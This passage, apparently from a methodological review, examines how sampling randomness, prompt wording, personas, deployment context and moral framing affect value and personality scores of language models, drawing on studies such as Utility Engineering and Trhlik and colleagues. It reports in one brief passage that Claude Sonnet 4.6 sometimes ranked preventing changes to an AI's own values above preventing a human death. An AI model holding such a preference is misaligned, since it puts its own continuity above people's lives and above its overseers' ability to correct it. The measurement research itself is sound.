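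Spreading the tasks also saves money. The full set cost more than $47,000 to run, while about 14 tasks per benchmark are projected to cost $8,144 and still give a reliability of 0.71. Hardy and colleagues offer this reliability target as an illustration. They chose it because it corresponds to 2.5 times as much signal as noise, in line with detection limits in laboratory chemistry. They also ranked the models using random subsets of 15 tasks per benchmark, and these rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.93 with the full one. This supports the claim that most of the tasks are redundant for ranking these models, though the smaller test may have the same faults as the full one.

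Adding benchmarks does not automatically improve a ranking. When Hardy and colleagues removed benchmarks one at a time, reliability fell most without CORE-Bench Hard, which has only 45 tasks but distinguishes the models best. Their adjusted ranking also agreed better with results on four other agent benchmarks than a simple average of scores did, with a mean rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.79 compared with 0.46. These comparisons covered 6 to 20 models, and the intervals for the improvement included zero for each benchmark.

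All of these are capability scores, which record whether an agent solved a task, so the sizes of their variance components are weak evidence about value scores. The algebra of the ceiling carries over because it depends only on which facet has few conditions. A value test with 300 dilemmas in a single questionnaire format has the same weakness as a benchmark with 300 tasks and two scaffolds. The dependence on the object of measurement, already seen for questionnaires in the persona data, also carries over.

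The gain from pooling is less certain to carry over. Pooling helped because models that do well on one agent benchmark tend to do well on others, so σ²_m was more than twice as large as the interaction between model and benchmark. A questionnaire, a set of dilemmas and a set of advice requests might all be designed to measure benevolence and still rank the models differently. This is plausible because Ye and colleagues report that questionnaires and open-ended answers often disagree. Pooling would then reduce the error only slowly. The researcher would first have to find out whether the three instruments measure the same thing, because an average over them may not describe how a model behaves in any of the three settings.

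## Sampling randomness and prompt wording

Given a prompt, a model assigns a probability to each possible answer and samples one. Running the same prompt again samples from the same probabilities, whereas rewording it may change them. The average over many runs of one prompt therefore approaches the model's expected answer to that particular wording.

Suppose a model chooses honesty over loyalty in a dilemma 70% of the time under one wording and 50% under another, and a researcher uses only the first. After a thousand runs, she can estimate the 70% to within about three percentage points. But the average over both wordings is 60%, so her estimate of that average is still about ten points off, and more runs with the same wording won't reduce this error.

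If she instead uses n_w wordings and runs each of them n_r times, the error variance from these two sources is

σ²_wording/n_w + σ²_r/(n_w n_r)

where σ²_wording stands for all the variance between wordings that matters for her claim. The second term depends only on the total number of answers. With 50 answers it is σ²_r/50, whether they come from one wording or from fifty. The first term is smallest with fifty. For the same number of answers, a new wording is therefore never worse than another run, provided that it is an acceptable one. Repeated runs are still necessary for estimating the two components separately.

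### What temperature zero hides

Many researchers set the temperature to zero so that a model gives the same answer every time. When there are two options, the model's log-odds at temperature T are its log-odds at temperature 1 divided by T. As T approaches zero, the probability of the more likely option approaches 100%, however small its lead. A temperature of zero therefore removes sampling randomness from the data, but it can also overstate or understate the effect of wording. The following invented example uses two wordings of one dilemma and scores the model's choice as 1 for honesty and 0 for loyalty.

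| Chance of choosing honesty at temperature 1 (wording 1, wording 2) | Sampling variance at temperature 1 | Wording variance at temperature 1 | Sampling variance at zero | Wording variance at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55%, 45% | 0.2475 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 95%, 60% | 0.1438 | 0.0306 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the model is almost indifferent between honesty and loyalty, and the wording hardly matters. At temperature zero, however, it always chooses honesty under one wording and loyalty under the other, so all the variance appears to come from wording. In the second row, the wording makes a difference of 35 percentage points, which does not show up at temperature zero.

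The second case may have occurred in the study by Nguyen and Ahmad, which asked models how important God is on a scale from 1 to 10. The open model Qwen2.5-3B gave the same answer under all thirty system prompts at temperature zero. Ten runs of a single prompt at temperature 1 had a standard deviation of 0.97, so other answers had some probability, and the prompts may have changed those probabilities without changing the most likely answer. GPT-4o-mini showed the opposite pattern on the same question, with no variation over ten runs and a standard deviation of 0.71 over the thirty prompts.

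Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee identical answers. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* that parallel processing and the grouping of requests on a server can still produce small differences in the calculation.

The most likely answer can also be a poor guide to what a model usually says. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) asked four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters 143 questions from the World Values Survey and compared their answers with those of national samples. He rescaled all answers to run from 0 to 1 and measured the distance between model and country as the mean squared difference. When Mistral 7B reasoned before answering, its distance from the United States was 0.022 with random sampling and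 0.188 when it always took the most likely next word. Two Western countries in his data typically differ by 0.009 to 0.024, and the largest difference between any two countries, Germany and Iran, is 0.069. Changing the sampling setting thus moved the model from about the distance of another Western country to far beyond the largest difference between countries. Most users talk to models that sample, so researchers should also sample when they make claims about actual use.

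### Repeated value questions

*Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest case of a model that is stable under repetition but not under rewording. They gave four small open models the 40-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire and 1,613 everyday dilemmas, and asked every question ten times. Their flip rate is the share of questions on which a model changed its answer at least once.

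| Model | Flip rate, questionnaire (six possible ratings) | Flip rate, dilemmas (two possible actions) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.5% | 27.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.4% |

Mistral-7B gave the same questionnaire ratings every time the same prompt was repeated, but it kept only about 21% of them after small changes to the prompt. Checking reliability only by repeating the prompt would therefore have made its value scores look perfectly reliable.

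High flip rates are harder to interpret because a question counts as flipped if even one of its ten answers differs, and a change from 5 to 6 counts as much as a change from 1 to 6. If every answer had a 14% chance of differing from the model's usual one, about 78% of questions would flip over ten runs, which is roughly the rate for Llama-3-8B. The flip rate also depends on the number of options. When Du and colleagues gave GLM4-9B six options instead of two in the dilemmas, its flip rate for actions rose from 0% to 57.6%. A variance component is more informative because it reflects the size of the changes and does not grow with the number of runs.

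The number of runs needed depends on what the researcher calculates from them. Libovický found that the mean squared difference needs about 100 runs to come within 0.005 of its final value. Most of the earlier studies he lists used between one and ten. The number is this high partly because noise always increases the expected squared distance, so it does not cancel out across questions. If the researcher averages *n* runs before squaring, noise adds σ²_r/n to the expected distance on every question. With a sampling variance (σ²_r) of 0.05 on the scale from 0 to 1, a single run would make a model look 0.05 further from every country than it is, which is more than the distance between most Western countries. With 100 runs, the excess is 0.0005.

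Libovický also used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares how often a model and a population give each possible answer. This measure needed several hundred runs, probably in part because some answers are rare. An answer with a probability of 1% will be missing from 100 runs more than a third of the time.

Libovický obtained these numbers with one set of wordings, and he notes that other wordings or a different order of questions might change the results. A hundred runs therefore give a precise distance for only one version of the questionnaire. A researcher planning a hundred runs would usually learn more from twenty versions with five runs each.

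### Nguyen and Ahmad's noise-to-signal ratio

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell had already questioned tests of cultural alignment in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). Nguyen and Ahmad report that Khan and colleagues tested five leading models and found failures of stability, extrapolability and steerability. Results are stable if they hold when the test changes. They are extrapolable if a model's agreement with a culture on some issues predicts its agreement on others. A model is steerable if a prompt can reliably make it answer like members of a given culture. But Khan and colleagues treated instability as a single phenomenon, so their results do not show whether more runs or more wordings would reduce it more.

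Nguyen and Ahmad separate the two. In symbols, their noise-to-signal ratio is

(σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

where σ_seed is the standard deviation over ten runs of one neutral prompt, σ_prompt the standard deviation over single runs of the thirty system prompts, and σ_culture the standard deviation of the models' average answers to that question. Besides exceeding 1 in 49 of 117 cases, the ratio exceeded 2 in 14, and its median was 0.87. The highest value was 5.56, for the Arabic-language model AceGPT-7B on abortion. GPT-4o was above 1 on six of ten questions, while GPT-4o-mini, from the same company and tested in the same way, had a median of 0.00.

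They also placed the models on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which arranges countries by their survey answers. One axis runs from survival to self-expression values and the other from traditional to secular-rational values. Changing the tone of the system prompt moved Qwen2.5-3B by at most 0.11 units but Mistral-7B by 2.41. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are about 2.4 units apart in the neutral tone, so a friendlier or harsher opening sentence can shift a model's position as much as switching between these two models. The broader result was more consistent, with all ten models that gave enough answers to be placed on the map falling in its self-expressive half under the neutral prompts.

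It is easier to judge the ratio after converting it to a reliability. Suppose the measured spread between models is the true one, and let *a* and *b* be σ_seed and σ_prompt divided by σ_culture, so that the ratio is R = a + b. If the two kinds of noise are independent, their variances add up, and the reliability of a single answer is

1 / (1 + a² + b²)

For a given R, the sum a² + b² is largest (R²) when all the noise comes from one source and smallest (R²/2) when a and b are equal.

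| Ratio | Reliability if all the noise has one source | Reliability if both sources are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

A ratio of 1 therefore corresponds to a reliability between 0.50 and 0.67. This is a lenient threshold for a single answer, because a reliability of 0.80 would require a ratio no higher than 0.50 to 0.71.

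In other respects the ratio is too strict. Adding standard deviations overstates the combined noise by up to 41%. If we instead add the variances and take the square root, the ratio remains above 1 in about 37 of the 117 cases, based on Nguyen and Ahmad's published, rounded values.

The ratio can also count sampling randomness twice. The paper is inconsistent about the commercial models' temperature, but according to its most detailed account, they ran at the provider's default in every stage. If so, their answers to the thirty prompts differ partly by chance. For example, GPT-4o-mini's answers about whether it had signed a petition had a standard deviation of 0.52 over ten seeds and 0.45 over thirty prompts. Chance alone could explain all the variation between prompts, so the best estimate of the wording effect is zero. The published ratio is 1.78, but it would be 0.96 if the sampling noise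 were counted once.

The correction is impossible for Claude Sonnet 4.6 because the study has no usable measure of the model's sampling noise. Sampling noise, rather than wording, may therefore explain some of Claude's 25 changed answers on homosexuality, and its median ratio of 0.46 is a rough indication at best.

The ratio's denominator, the standard deviation of the models' averages, is also uncertain. With twelve models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.71 to 1.70 times the estimate if the averages are normally distributed, so a reported ratio of 1 is compatible with true ratios from about 0.59 to 1.41. The denominator also depends on the panel, which includes several small and fairly old models. The same noise would give higher ratios in a panel of more similar models.

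The ratio applies to a single answer, but the positions on the map are averages over ten prompts. If a ratio of 1 came entirely from wording, averaging over thirty independent wordings would raise the reliability from 0.50 to 0.97. The real gain would be smaller because the thirty prompts share three tones and so are not fully independent. Nguyen and Ahmad recommend leaving out questions with a ratio above 1 when interpreting a model's cultural position. Keeping these questions and averaging over more wordings seems better in most cases, because leaving them out changes what the score measures.

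### Studies with repeated samples for every prompt

Running every prompt several times avoids the double counting. Haase and colleagues wrote ten prompts asking for unusual uses of a plastic bottle and ran each one 100 times on each of twelve models, including GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They counted the ideas and used an automated scorer to rate their originality. The variance broke down as follows, with the interaction for the number of ideas calculated as the remainder.

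| Source | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model × prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated sample | 10.6% | 33.7% |

If each prompt had been run only once, the last two rows would have merged into a residual of about 23% for originality. Both columns score the same texts, but sampling randomness accounts for three times as much of the variance in one score as in the other. An estimate of its share from questionnaire ratings may therefore not hold for scores of free text.

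The prompt component in this study gives little information about the effect of rewording a prompt without changing its meaning, because five of the ten prompts used deliberately different strategies, such as giving an example or telling the model to be a highly creative person. Only four made minor changes to the basic version, such as spelling errors or a different order of information.

Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, used paraphrases only. They told ten models from the Mistral and Qwen families to act as shoppers with different ages, jobs and incomes and asked whether they wanted to buy a product. The study concerns market research, but the design would suit a value test with personas. The equation for the log-odds that persona *i* says "yes" to paraphrase *j* is

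logit(p_ij) = logit(p_i) + u_j + ε_ij

The term u_j is a shift that paraphrase *j* causes in all personas, and ε_ij is a shift specific to one persona. The share ρ of the wording variance due to the common shift was between 0.09 and 0.48 in the nine models for which it could be estimated.

Helm and Priebe tested how often a standard analysis would report a difference that does not exist. They divided paraphrases of the same sentence about buying sneakers into two groups and tested whether the personas preferred one group. With 50 personas, five paraphrases and five runs each, a conventional sign test found a significant preference in 35% to 71% of trials for these nine models, although the error rate should be 5%. The sign test treats the 50 personas as independent evidence, but a paraphrase that happens to encourage buying affects many of them at once. Treating paraphrases as fixed in this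 way is the same mistake as treating situations as fixed. Doubling the number of runs raised the error rate for eight of the nine models and left it unchanged for the other. A test that treats the paraphrases as the units of evidence had error rates between 2% and 7%.

Helm and Priebe also compared sneakers with boots. With 50 personas and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, their test detected a difference in 90% of trials with twenty paraphrases run five times each, but in only 29% with five paraphrases run twenty times each. This contrast probably overstates the benefit of using more paraphrases. The test compares the observed difference with those produced by randomly reversing the signs of the paraphrases' results. Five paraphrases allow only 32 combinations of signs, and two of these always give a difference as large as the observed one. If the test used all 32, its p-value could not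 fall below 2/32, or about 0.06. Because it draws combinations at random, the p-value can fall below 0.05 by chance, but even a very large difference will often miss significance. No model's detection rate exceeded 67% with five paraphrases, whereas two models reached 100% with twenty. The direction of the result still agrees with the formula for the error variance.

### Artefacts in persona questionnaires

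Instructions, persona descriptions and answer labels can also change without any intended change in meaning. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) varied four such parts of the prompt together and compared their effect with that of the persona itself. They tested 13 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on two personality questionnaires, the 44-item Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad, which measures traits such as narcissism. Each model played five personas, with five versions each of the persona description, the task instruction, the item and the option symbols (1–5, I–V, A–E, a–e and x1–x5). All combinations make 5⁵ = 3,125 prompts per model and item.

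Schwager and colleagues read the probability of each option directly from the model instead of sampling answers, which removes sampling randomness without the distortions of temperature zero. They measured the difference between two sets of probabilities with the Wasserstein distance, which is the amount of probability that has to move multiplied by the number of scale points it moves. If all the probability is on 3 under one prompt and split equally between 3 and 4 under another, the distance is 0.5. On the Big Five Inventory, the probabilities from two supposedly equivalent prompts for the same persona and item were on average between 0.50 and 1.05 scale points apart, depending on the model.

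To compare this with the effect of the personas, they calculated a distance-based R² for each of the five components. The *artefact share* is

sum of R² for the four equivalent components / (the same sum + R² for persona)

Suppose R² is 0.15 for instructions, 0.10 for symbols, 0.03 for persona wording, 0.02 for item wording and 0.20 for the personas themselves. The artefact share is then 0.30/(0.30 + 0.20) = 60%, although the four artefact components account for only 30% of the total variation.

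In the study, many items had an artefact share above 50%. Personas mattered more in larger models, but some items stayed above 50% even at 14 billion parameters. On the Short Dark Triad, the median artefact share was between 80% and 100% for most models. In *Stable Personas*, by contrast, persona accounted for 92% of the variance in questionnaire scores. Those personas included an explicit level of symptoms, whereas one of Schwager and colleagues' personas is a 28-year-old who likes photography, yoga and late-night coding. That description implies little about how narcissistic the person is, so a small persona effect is partly due to the choice of personas.

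The 50% mark is also less meaningful than it looks, because four of the formula's five components count towards the artefact share. If all five had the same R², that share would be 80%.

In most models, changing the instructions or option symbols shifted the answers more than rewording the persona or the item did. Qwen models reacted most to instructions and Llama models to symbols. Schwager and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions makes them very responsive to the required answer format, which weakens the persona's influence on the answer. The scoring method may also contribute, because a new set of symbols changes the words whose probabilities the researchers read, while rewording "Is talkative" as "Has a lot to say" leaves those words unchanged. Some symbols also have other uses in English. For example, "I" is the Roman numeral for the first option and also the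 first word of many ordinary replies. The instructions also differed more from one another than the items did, in length, order and the rules they imposed.

The study's main limitation is that it reads a model's answer from the probabilities for the first word. These do not always match what the model writes when it answers in full, and two of the Ministral models put more than 30% of the probability on words that were not options. Probability outside the options can't fully explain why answers moved, because Qwen3-8B put only 0.1% there and its answers still moved by 0.63 points on average. The study did not cover repeated sampling, larger commercial models or value questionnaires, so the results may not hold for them. It also had no human comparison group, and people react to the format of a questionnaire too.

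The artefact share also includes effects that do not matter for comparing personas. An instruction that raises every persona's rating by half a point adds to the share, but it does not change the differences between personas that all receive it. An interaction does change them, for example when an instruction raises one persona's rating and lowers another's. The artefact share leaves interactions out. Schwager and colleagues report that the five components left a large part of the variation unexplained. Because they read probabilities and drew no samples, this remainder cannot be due to chance and must consist almost entirely of interactions. The artefact share is therefore a useful warning for anyone who compares scores from studies with different prompts, but the size of the interactions would be more informative about the ranking of personas within one study.

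### Do the variants mean the same thing?

Every estimate of a wording effect assumes that the wordings are equivalent. If two versions of a question differ in meaning, a model should answer them differently, and the variance between them is no longer error. This is a serious objection to the studies in this section. Nguyen and Ahmad's system prompts describe the respondent as "an average human being", "an individual" or "a world citizen", and people might well expect a world citizen to have different views on national pride than the other two. In Schwager and colleagues' example, the original persona sometimes puts off reviewing her finances, but one paraphrase describes a different person, who has "financial struggles" and feels "the heavy weight of economic pressure".

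Schwager and colleagues reply that nobody can verify equivalence exhaustively. By "equivalent" they mean prompts that researchers might realistically use for the same purpose, and they took most of their variants from published studies. They note that the persona and item wordings, whose equivalence is easiest to dispute, had the smallest effects, and that option symbols have no content that could differ in meaning.

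The reply is convincing for the symbols but weaker for the instructions, whose equivalence they call "close to definitional". Only one of the five instructions reminds the model of its persona, by telling it to answer in a way that matches its description. Some have the model rate how well a statement describes it, and others how much it agrees with the statement.

The appeal to realistic use is the better argument, and it fits generalizability theory, in which the researcher decides which wordings are acceptable substitutes. If two research teams use different instructions and both report their results as the model's benevolence score, a difference caused by the instructions is an error in that claim, even if the instructions differ subtly in meaning. If the researcher decides that the difference matters, she should treat the two versions as a fixed facet and report separate scores.

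She can check equivalence to some extent by giving the variants to people. Du and colleagues had three students answer both the original and the paraphrased questions. Their answers to the two versions agreed 95% of the time on the questionnaire and 91% on a sample of the dilemmas. Some of the disagreement may arise because people do not always give the same answer twice. Mistral-7B's retention of 21% is far lower. The comparison is rough because the students did not answer the versions with spelling errors or altered options. Still, differences in meaning that leave people's answers almost unchanged are unlikely to explain such a large drop.

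The direction of the changes is further evidence of whether a rewording altered the meaning. A real difference in meaning should move most models the same way and produce a large σ²_w, whereas idiosyncratic reactions to particular words show up in σ²_mw. This test is not conclusive, because models with similar training may share a reaction to an irrelevant phrase, but it can identify variants that deserve a second look. In Nguyen and Ahmad's study, the friendly and combative prompts both moved the models on average towards self-expression and secular values. Many of these prompts ask for an "honest" or "frank" answer, which the neutral ones do not, and people asked to be frank might also give less conventional answers. It is therefore better to treat tone as a separate fixed facet with three conditions, and the ten phrasings within each tone as the sample of wordings.

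Rewording a question can also affect whether a model answers it. Nguyen and Ahmad at first asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT-7B sometimes refused the original question, "How important is God in your life?" The reworded question was the least reliable of the ten, with a median ratio of 1.45. When they restored the original wording, the median fell to 0.95, and the abortion question became the least reliable. Researchers who paraphrase a question to avoid refusals should therefore check the refusal rate and variance under both versions before combining their scores.

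## Framing, deployment context and language

A rewording should leave the question unchanged, so a different answer counts as error. Changes in framing, deployment context or language alter more than the phrasing, so a different answer may be justified. A framing emphasizes particular facts or reasons, a deployment context gives the choice a purpose and an audience, and a translation places the question in another speech community. For example, a ghostwriter can praise one country in a travel video and another in a school essay without changing her mind about either.

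Whether such a change counts as error depends on the claim being made, as with any fixed or random facet. It also matters whether all models change in the same way.

### Common shifts and interactions

Suppose several models answer in several contexts, and we average over situations and wordings. The score of model *m* in context *c* is then

X_mc = μ + ν_m + ν_c + ν_mc

where ν_c is the shift that the context causes in all models alike and ν_mc is the additional shift in one model. In the following invented example, two models have scores for care on a scale from 1 to 7, first when giving personal advice and then when writing a news article.

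| | Model A | Model B | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common shift only | 5 → 6 | 4 → 5 | 1 → 1 |
| Interaction, same order | 5 → 6.5 | 4 → 4.5 | 1 → 2 |
| Interaction, new order | 5 → 4 | 4 → 6 | 1 → −2 |

As with other facets, the variance of the common shifts, σ²_c, lowers only Φ, while the interaction variance, σ²_mc, also lowers Eρ². A researcher who tests only model A sees a one-point change in the first row and cannot tell whether other models would have changed too. If she tests several models in two contexts, the average change estimates the common shift, and the variance of the change across models estimates 2σ²_mc plus noise.

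Many studies compare options, such as countries or outcomes, within one model. The options are the objects of measurement in these studies, and a context can reorder them in the same way in every model. That reordering does not affect how the models compare with one another.

### Coherent utilities

Some of the strongest claims that models have stable values rest on forced choices. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) argues that large models have coherent value systems and that the coherence increases with scale. Models chose between outcomes from a set of 500, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. In the largest models, the probability of a cycle, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, was below 1%. When asked an open-ended question, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option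 with the highest utility, as fitted from their forced choices, more than 60% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues also calculated exchange rates between goods, such as lives saved in different countries. They fitted the utility of N units of a good X with the curve

U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X

If goods X and Y have the same slope *a*, one unit of Y is worth exp[(b_Y − b_X)/a] units of X. By this method, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such a preference when asked directly, and they treat the exchange rate as a hidden value that only large-scale analysis reveals. One could equally treat the direct question as another context, where the model answers differently.

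*Utility Engineering* tests whether the utilities depend on superficial features of the prompt by repeating the measurement with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The new versions translated the questions from English into six other languages, introduced typing errors, rephrased the question, replaced the labels A and B, or placed the question after a long software task. The utilities correlated highly across all these versions, whereas randomly generated utilities did not.

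This is good evidence that each model's broad ordering of outcomes stays the same under such changes. It is little evidence about differences between models, because the correlations are calculated across outcomes and the two models come from the same company. Random utilities are also an easy baseline to beat. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of capable models resemble one another, so a high correlation between GPT-4o in English and GPT-4o in Arabic may reflect an ordering that most large models share. Comparing this correlation with those between different models would show how much of the agreement is specific to GPT-4o.

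Exchange rates can also be unstable even when correlations are high, because the rate is an exponential function of the difference in utility. Suppose *a* is 0.5 and two goods differ in utility by 1.15, which gives an exchange rate of exp(2.3), or about 10. If another context reduces the difference to 0.70, the rate falls to exp(1.4), or about 4. The utilities range from about −3 to 3, so shifts of 0.45 in a few of the 500 outcomes would hardly affect the correlation.

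### The same choices within a writing task

In the robustness checks, the software task was unrelated to the choice that followed. Trhlik and colleagues instead made the choice part of a task, such as writing a news article. Each model compared all 105 pairs of 15 countries on six traits, in both orders and 20 times per context. In a second experiment, the models chose between 50 outcomes similar to those in *Utility Engineering*. The two experiments produced more than 1.2 million choices. The models could reason before choosing, but the broad patterns were the same when they had to answer immediately.

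Across all five models, the choice of countries differed significantly in 111 of the 300 comparisons between contexts (37%). The share was 40% for the four subjective traits and 31% for the two factual ones, democracy and life expectancy. Trhlik and colleagues ran additional tests on one model, Llama-3.3-70B, to compare the effect of context with the effects of wording and sampling.

| What changed | Significant comparisons | Share |
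|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | 22 of 60 | 37% |
| Paraphrase | 3 of 30 | 10% |
| Sampling temperature | 8 of 150 | 5% |

Chance alone would make about 5% of comparisons significant, so temperature had no detectable effect. If the comparisons were independent, which is only partly true, the 95% intervals would be about 2% to 27% for paraphrases and 25% to 50% for context. Context therefore probably affects this model more than paraphrasing does. The difference may be smaller for other models, because Trhlik and colleagues chose Llama-3.3-70B as the most context-sensitive of their open models.

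These percentages count significant results, so unlike variance components, they depend on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. Suppose a context raises the probability of choosing an option from 50% to 55%. A standard test will detect this difference about 11% of the time with 100 choices per context and about 89% of the time with 2,000, although σ²_c is the same. Trhlik and colleagues' test can also miss real changes because it adds up the shifts over all 105 pairs of countries, so shifts in opposite directions partly cancel out. The 37% is strong evidence that context effects exist and are widespread, but it does not indicate how many contexts a dependable test would need.

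Compared with its own average over the five contexts, every model ranked countries of the Global South higher when writing a video script and countries of the Global North higher when answering the bare question. On the subjective traits, the gap between the two groups of countries varied by an average of 1.9 positions out of 15. An audit that uses only bare questions would therefore overstate how much all five models favour the North, relative to their average over these contexts. There were also lasting differences between the models, with Mistral, Qwen and Claude favouring the South overall on the subjective traits.

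### Broad order and fine distinctions

The experiment with 50 outcomes gives a more detailed picture of what stays the same. The rank correlation between two contexts averaged 0.96, yet 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Both results can be true because the outcomes differ so much. If σ²_o is the variance between outcomes and σ²_oc the variance of their interaction with context, the correlation between two contexts is approximately

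σ²_o / (σ²_o + σ²_oc)

A correlation of 0.96 implies that the interaction variance is about 4% of the variance between outcomes. The variance between outcomes is large because they include nuclear war, large debts and cures for diseases. Within a category where the variance between outcomes is only a tenth as large, the same interaction would reduce the correlation to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.042) = 0.70. The measured correlation for outcomes about human life in different regions averaged 0.88, and it was 0.71 between the two least similar contexts. Almost any context can therefore be used to test whether a model prefers saving lives to receiving money, but the choice of context can affect the results on which lives it prefers to save.

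Correlations for very small categories should be interpreted with care. The published percentages imply that the self-preservation category contains only four outcomes, so swapping two adjacent outcomes lowers the rank correlation from 1.00 to 0.80. An example from the same area is easier to interpret. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's own values above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three contexts.

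Trhlik and colleagues also report that exchange rates shift by a factor of 2.47 across the five contexts for the median pair of outcomes. They define an exchange rate as the ratio of two utilities, with "no change" set to zero, and calculate the factor by dividing the largest ratio across the contexts by the smallest. *Utility Engineering* instead defines it as the number of lives that one life is worth, so the 2.47 does not mean that a rate of ten lives becomes four or twenty-five. Ratios also become extreme when the utility in the denominator is close to zero, which may explain why the rate changes by a factor of 38 or more for one pair in twenty.

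The published factor of 2.47 is the largest of five ratios divided by the smallest. Such a factor also tends to increase with the number of contexts, whereas a variance does not. If the logarithm of the ratio is normally distributed over contexts, a factor of 2.47 implies a standard deviation of about 0.39, so a pair's ratio in one context typically differs from its average by a factor of about 1.5. With ten contexts, the same variance would produce a factor of about 3.3 between the largest and smallest ratios. The estimated standard deviation still includes sampling noise, but it is a better starting point for planning a test than the published factor.

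The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. *Utility Engineering* supports the claim that large models order very different outcomes coherently and that, in two models, irrelevant text and translation leave this order mostly intact. The later study confirms the broad order but shows that finer distinctions depend on the task, which contradicts the claim that a single exchange rate describes a model in all its uses.

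A model's underlying preferences could be stable even if its choices change with context, because a model writing a Reddit post may be predicting what such a post would contain, not expressing its own preference. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish a change in preference from a change in the model's inference about what the user expects. But even if the underlying preferences are stable, utilities measured with bare questions are a poor guide to what the model will write if its choices in ordinary tasks reflect the expected audience. Bare questions also have an audience and a register. In the experiments, they produced formal, hedged reasoning, and their outcome rankings were the second most unusual of the five contexts, after Reddit.

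None of this establishes how often context changes the ranking of models. A smaller experiment is more informative. Nine models each wrote 2,500 texts on 100 topics in the five contexts, and Trhlik and colleagues had the texts scored for six emotions and five personality traits. For the average trait, agreement between the contexts' rankings of the models was 0.66 on Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. This corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.58 between two contexts, so the order of the models changed considerably. However, the models' scores were so close together that small changes in score could easily change their order. The experiment also did not measure values.

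### Morally relevant framings

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, changed one moral consideration at a time, whereas a writing task changes the audience, tone and point of view together. In one of their 302 dilemmas, the only way to save a group of hostages is to kill the leader of a gang. A consequentialist version adds that the killing could prevent further deaths and crimes, an emotional version describes the hostages' screams, and a relational version makes the hostages the reader's own family. Sauter and Schirmer gave the dilemmas to 22 models and measured how often each model chose to break the moral rule, in this case "Do not kill". Each figure averages three forms of the question, both orders of the options and ten runs, so wording and sampling noise are small.

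Nearly all models broke the rule more often in the modified versions, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. The published averages and standard deviations for open and closed models make it possible to roughly separate the common shift from the interaction. These figures cover the 108 dilemmas that had all three modified versions. The last column gives the average shift in a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas.

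| Version | Average shift over models (points) | Standard deviation of the shift between models (points) | Average shift in people (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | 10.5 | 4.5 | 8.3 |
| Emotional | 6.4 | 3.1 | 10.5 |
| Relational | 5.3 | 3.4 | 12.2 |

In the original dilemmas, the models' rates of rule-breaking had a standard deviation of about 10 points. Halving the variance of the shifts gives an interaction variance between 5% and 12% of the variance due to lasting differences between models. The choice of version therefore has little effect on how the models rank on rule-breaking, although it changes their rates considerably. The interaction variance would probably be a larger percentage in a panel of more similar models.

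Sauter and Schirmer emphasize a different calculation, in which they predicted each model's rate in a modified version from its rate in the original. The slopes were 1.07, 0.87 and 0.89, and the confidence intervals all included 1, so they conclude that the framing acts as a constant offset. But a slope of 1 shows only that models with high and low original rates shift by similar amounts on average. Individual models can still differ widely. For example, the consequentialist version raised the rate by 17.5 points for Qwen3-8B but by only 5.3 points for GPT-5.1.

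Averages over many dilemmas also hide interactions with the situation. In a dilemma about banning a controversial user from a social media platform, some models switched from never to always breaking the rule when the consequences became explicit, while people shifted moderately. A researcher who uses only a few dilemmas would therefore find the differences between models less stable than the table suggests.

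The design partly explains the direction of the common shift, because every consequentialist or emotional version adds a reason to break the rule and none to follow it. These versions are also about ten to twelve words longer than the originals, and there was no control with irrelevant text of the same length. The relational versions are a cleaner test because they add only one or two words on average, so their shift is hard to attribute to length. Many people would consider that shift justified, since they accept stronger duties towards their own family.

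### Variation between people and between dilemmas

The survey provides a human comparison for the variance components. Each participant saw only one version of each dilemma. Sauter and Schirmer fitted a logistic model with random intercepts for participants and dilemmas. On the log-odds scale, the standard deviation was 0.55 for participants and 1.25 for dilemmas, giving variances of 0.30 and 1.56. The variance between dilemmas was therefore about five times the variance between participants. With the conventional residual variance of 3.29, participants account for about 6% of the total and dilemmas for 30%, leaving aside the effect of the versions.

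The residual includes the interaction between person and dilemma. Ranking people by their willingness to break rules using 20 dilemmas would have a reliability of about 0.30/(0.30 + 3.29/20) = 0.65 on this scale. The relational framing raised the log-odds by 0.68, more than one standard deviation of the participants' levels. If a questionnaire asked one group about strangers and another about relatives, researchers could mistake the framing effect for a difference in moral character.

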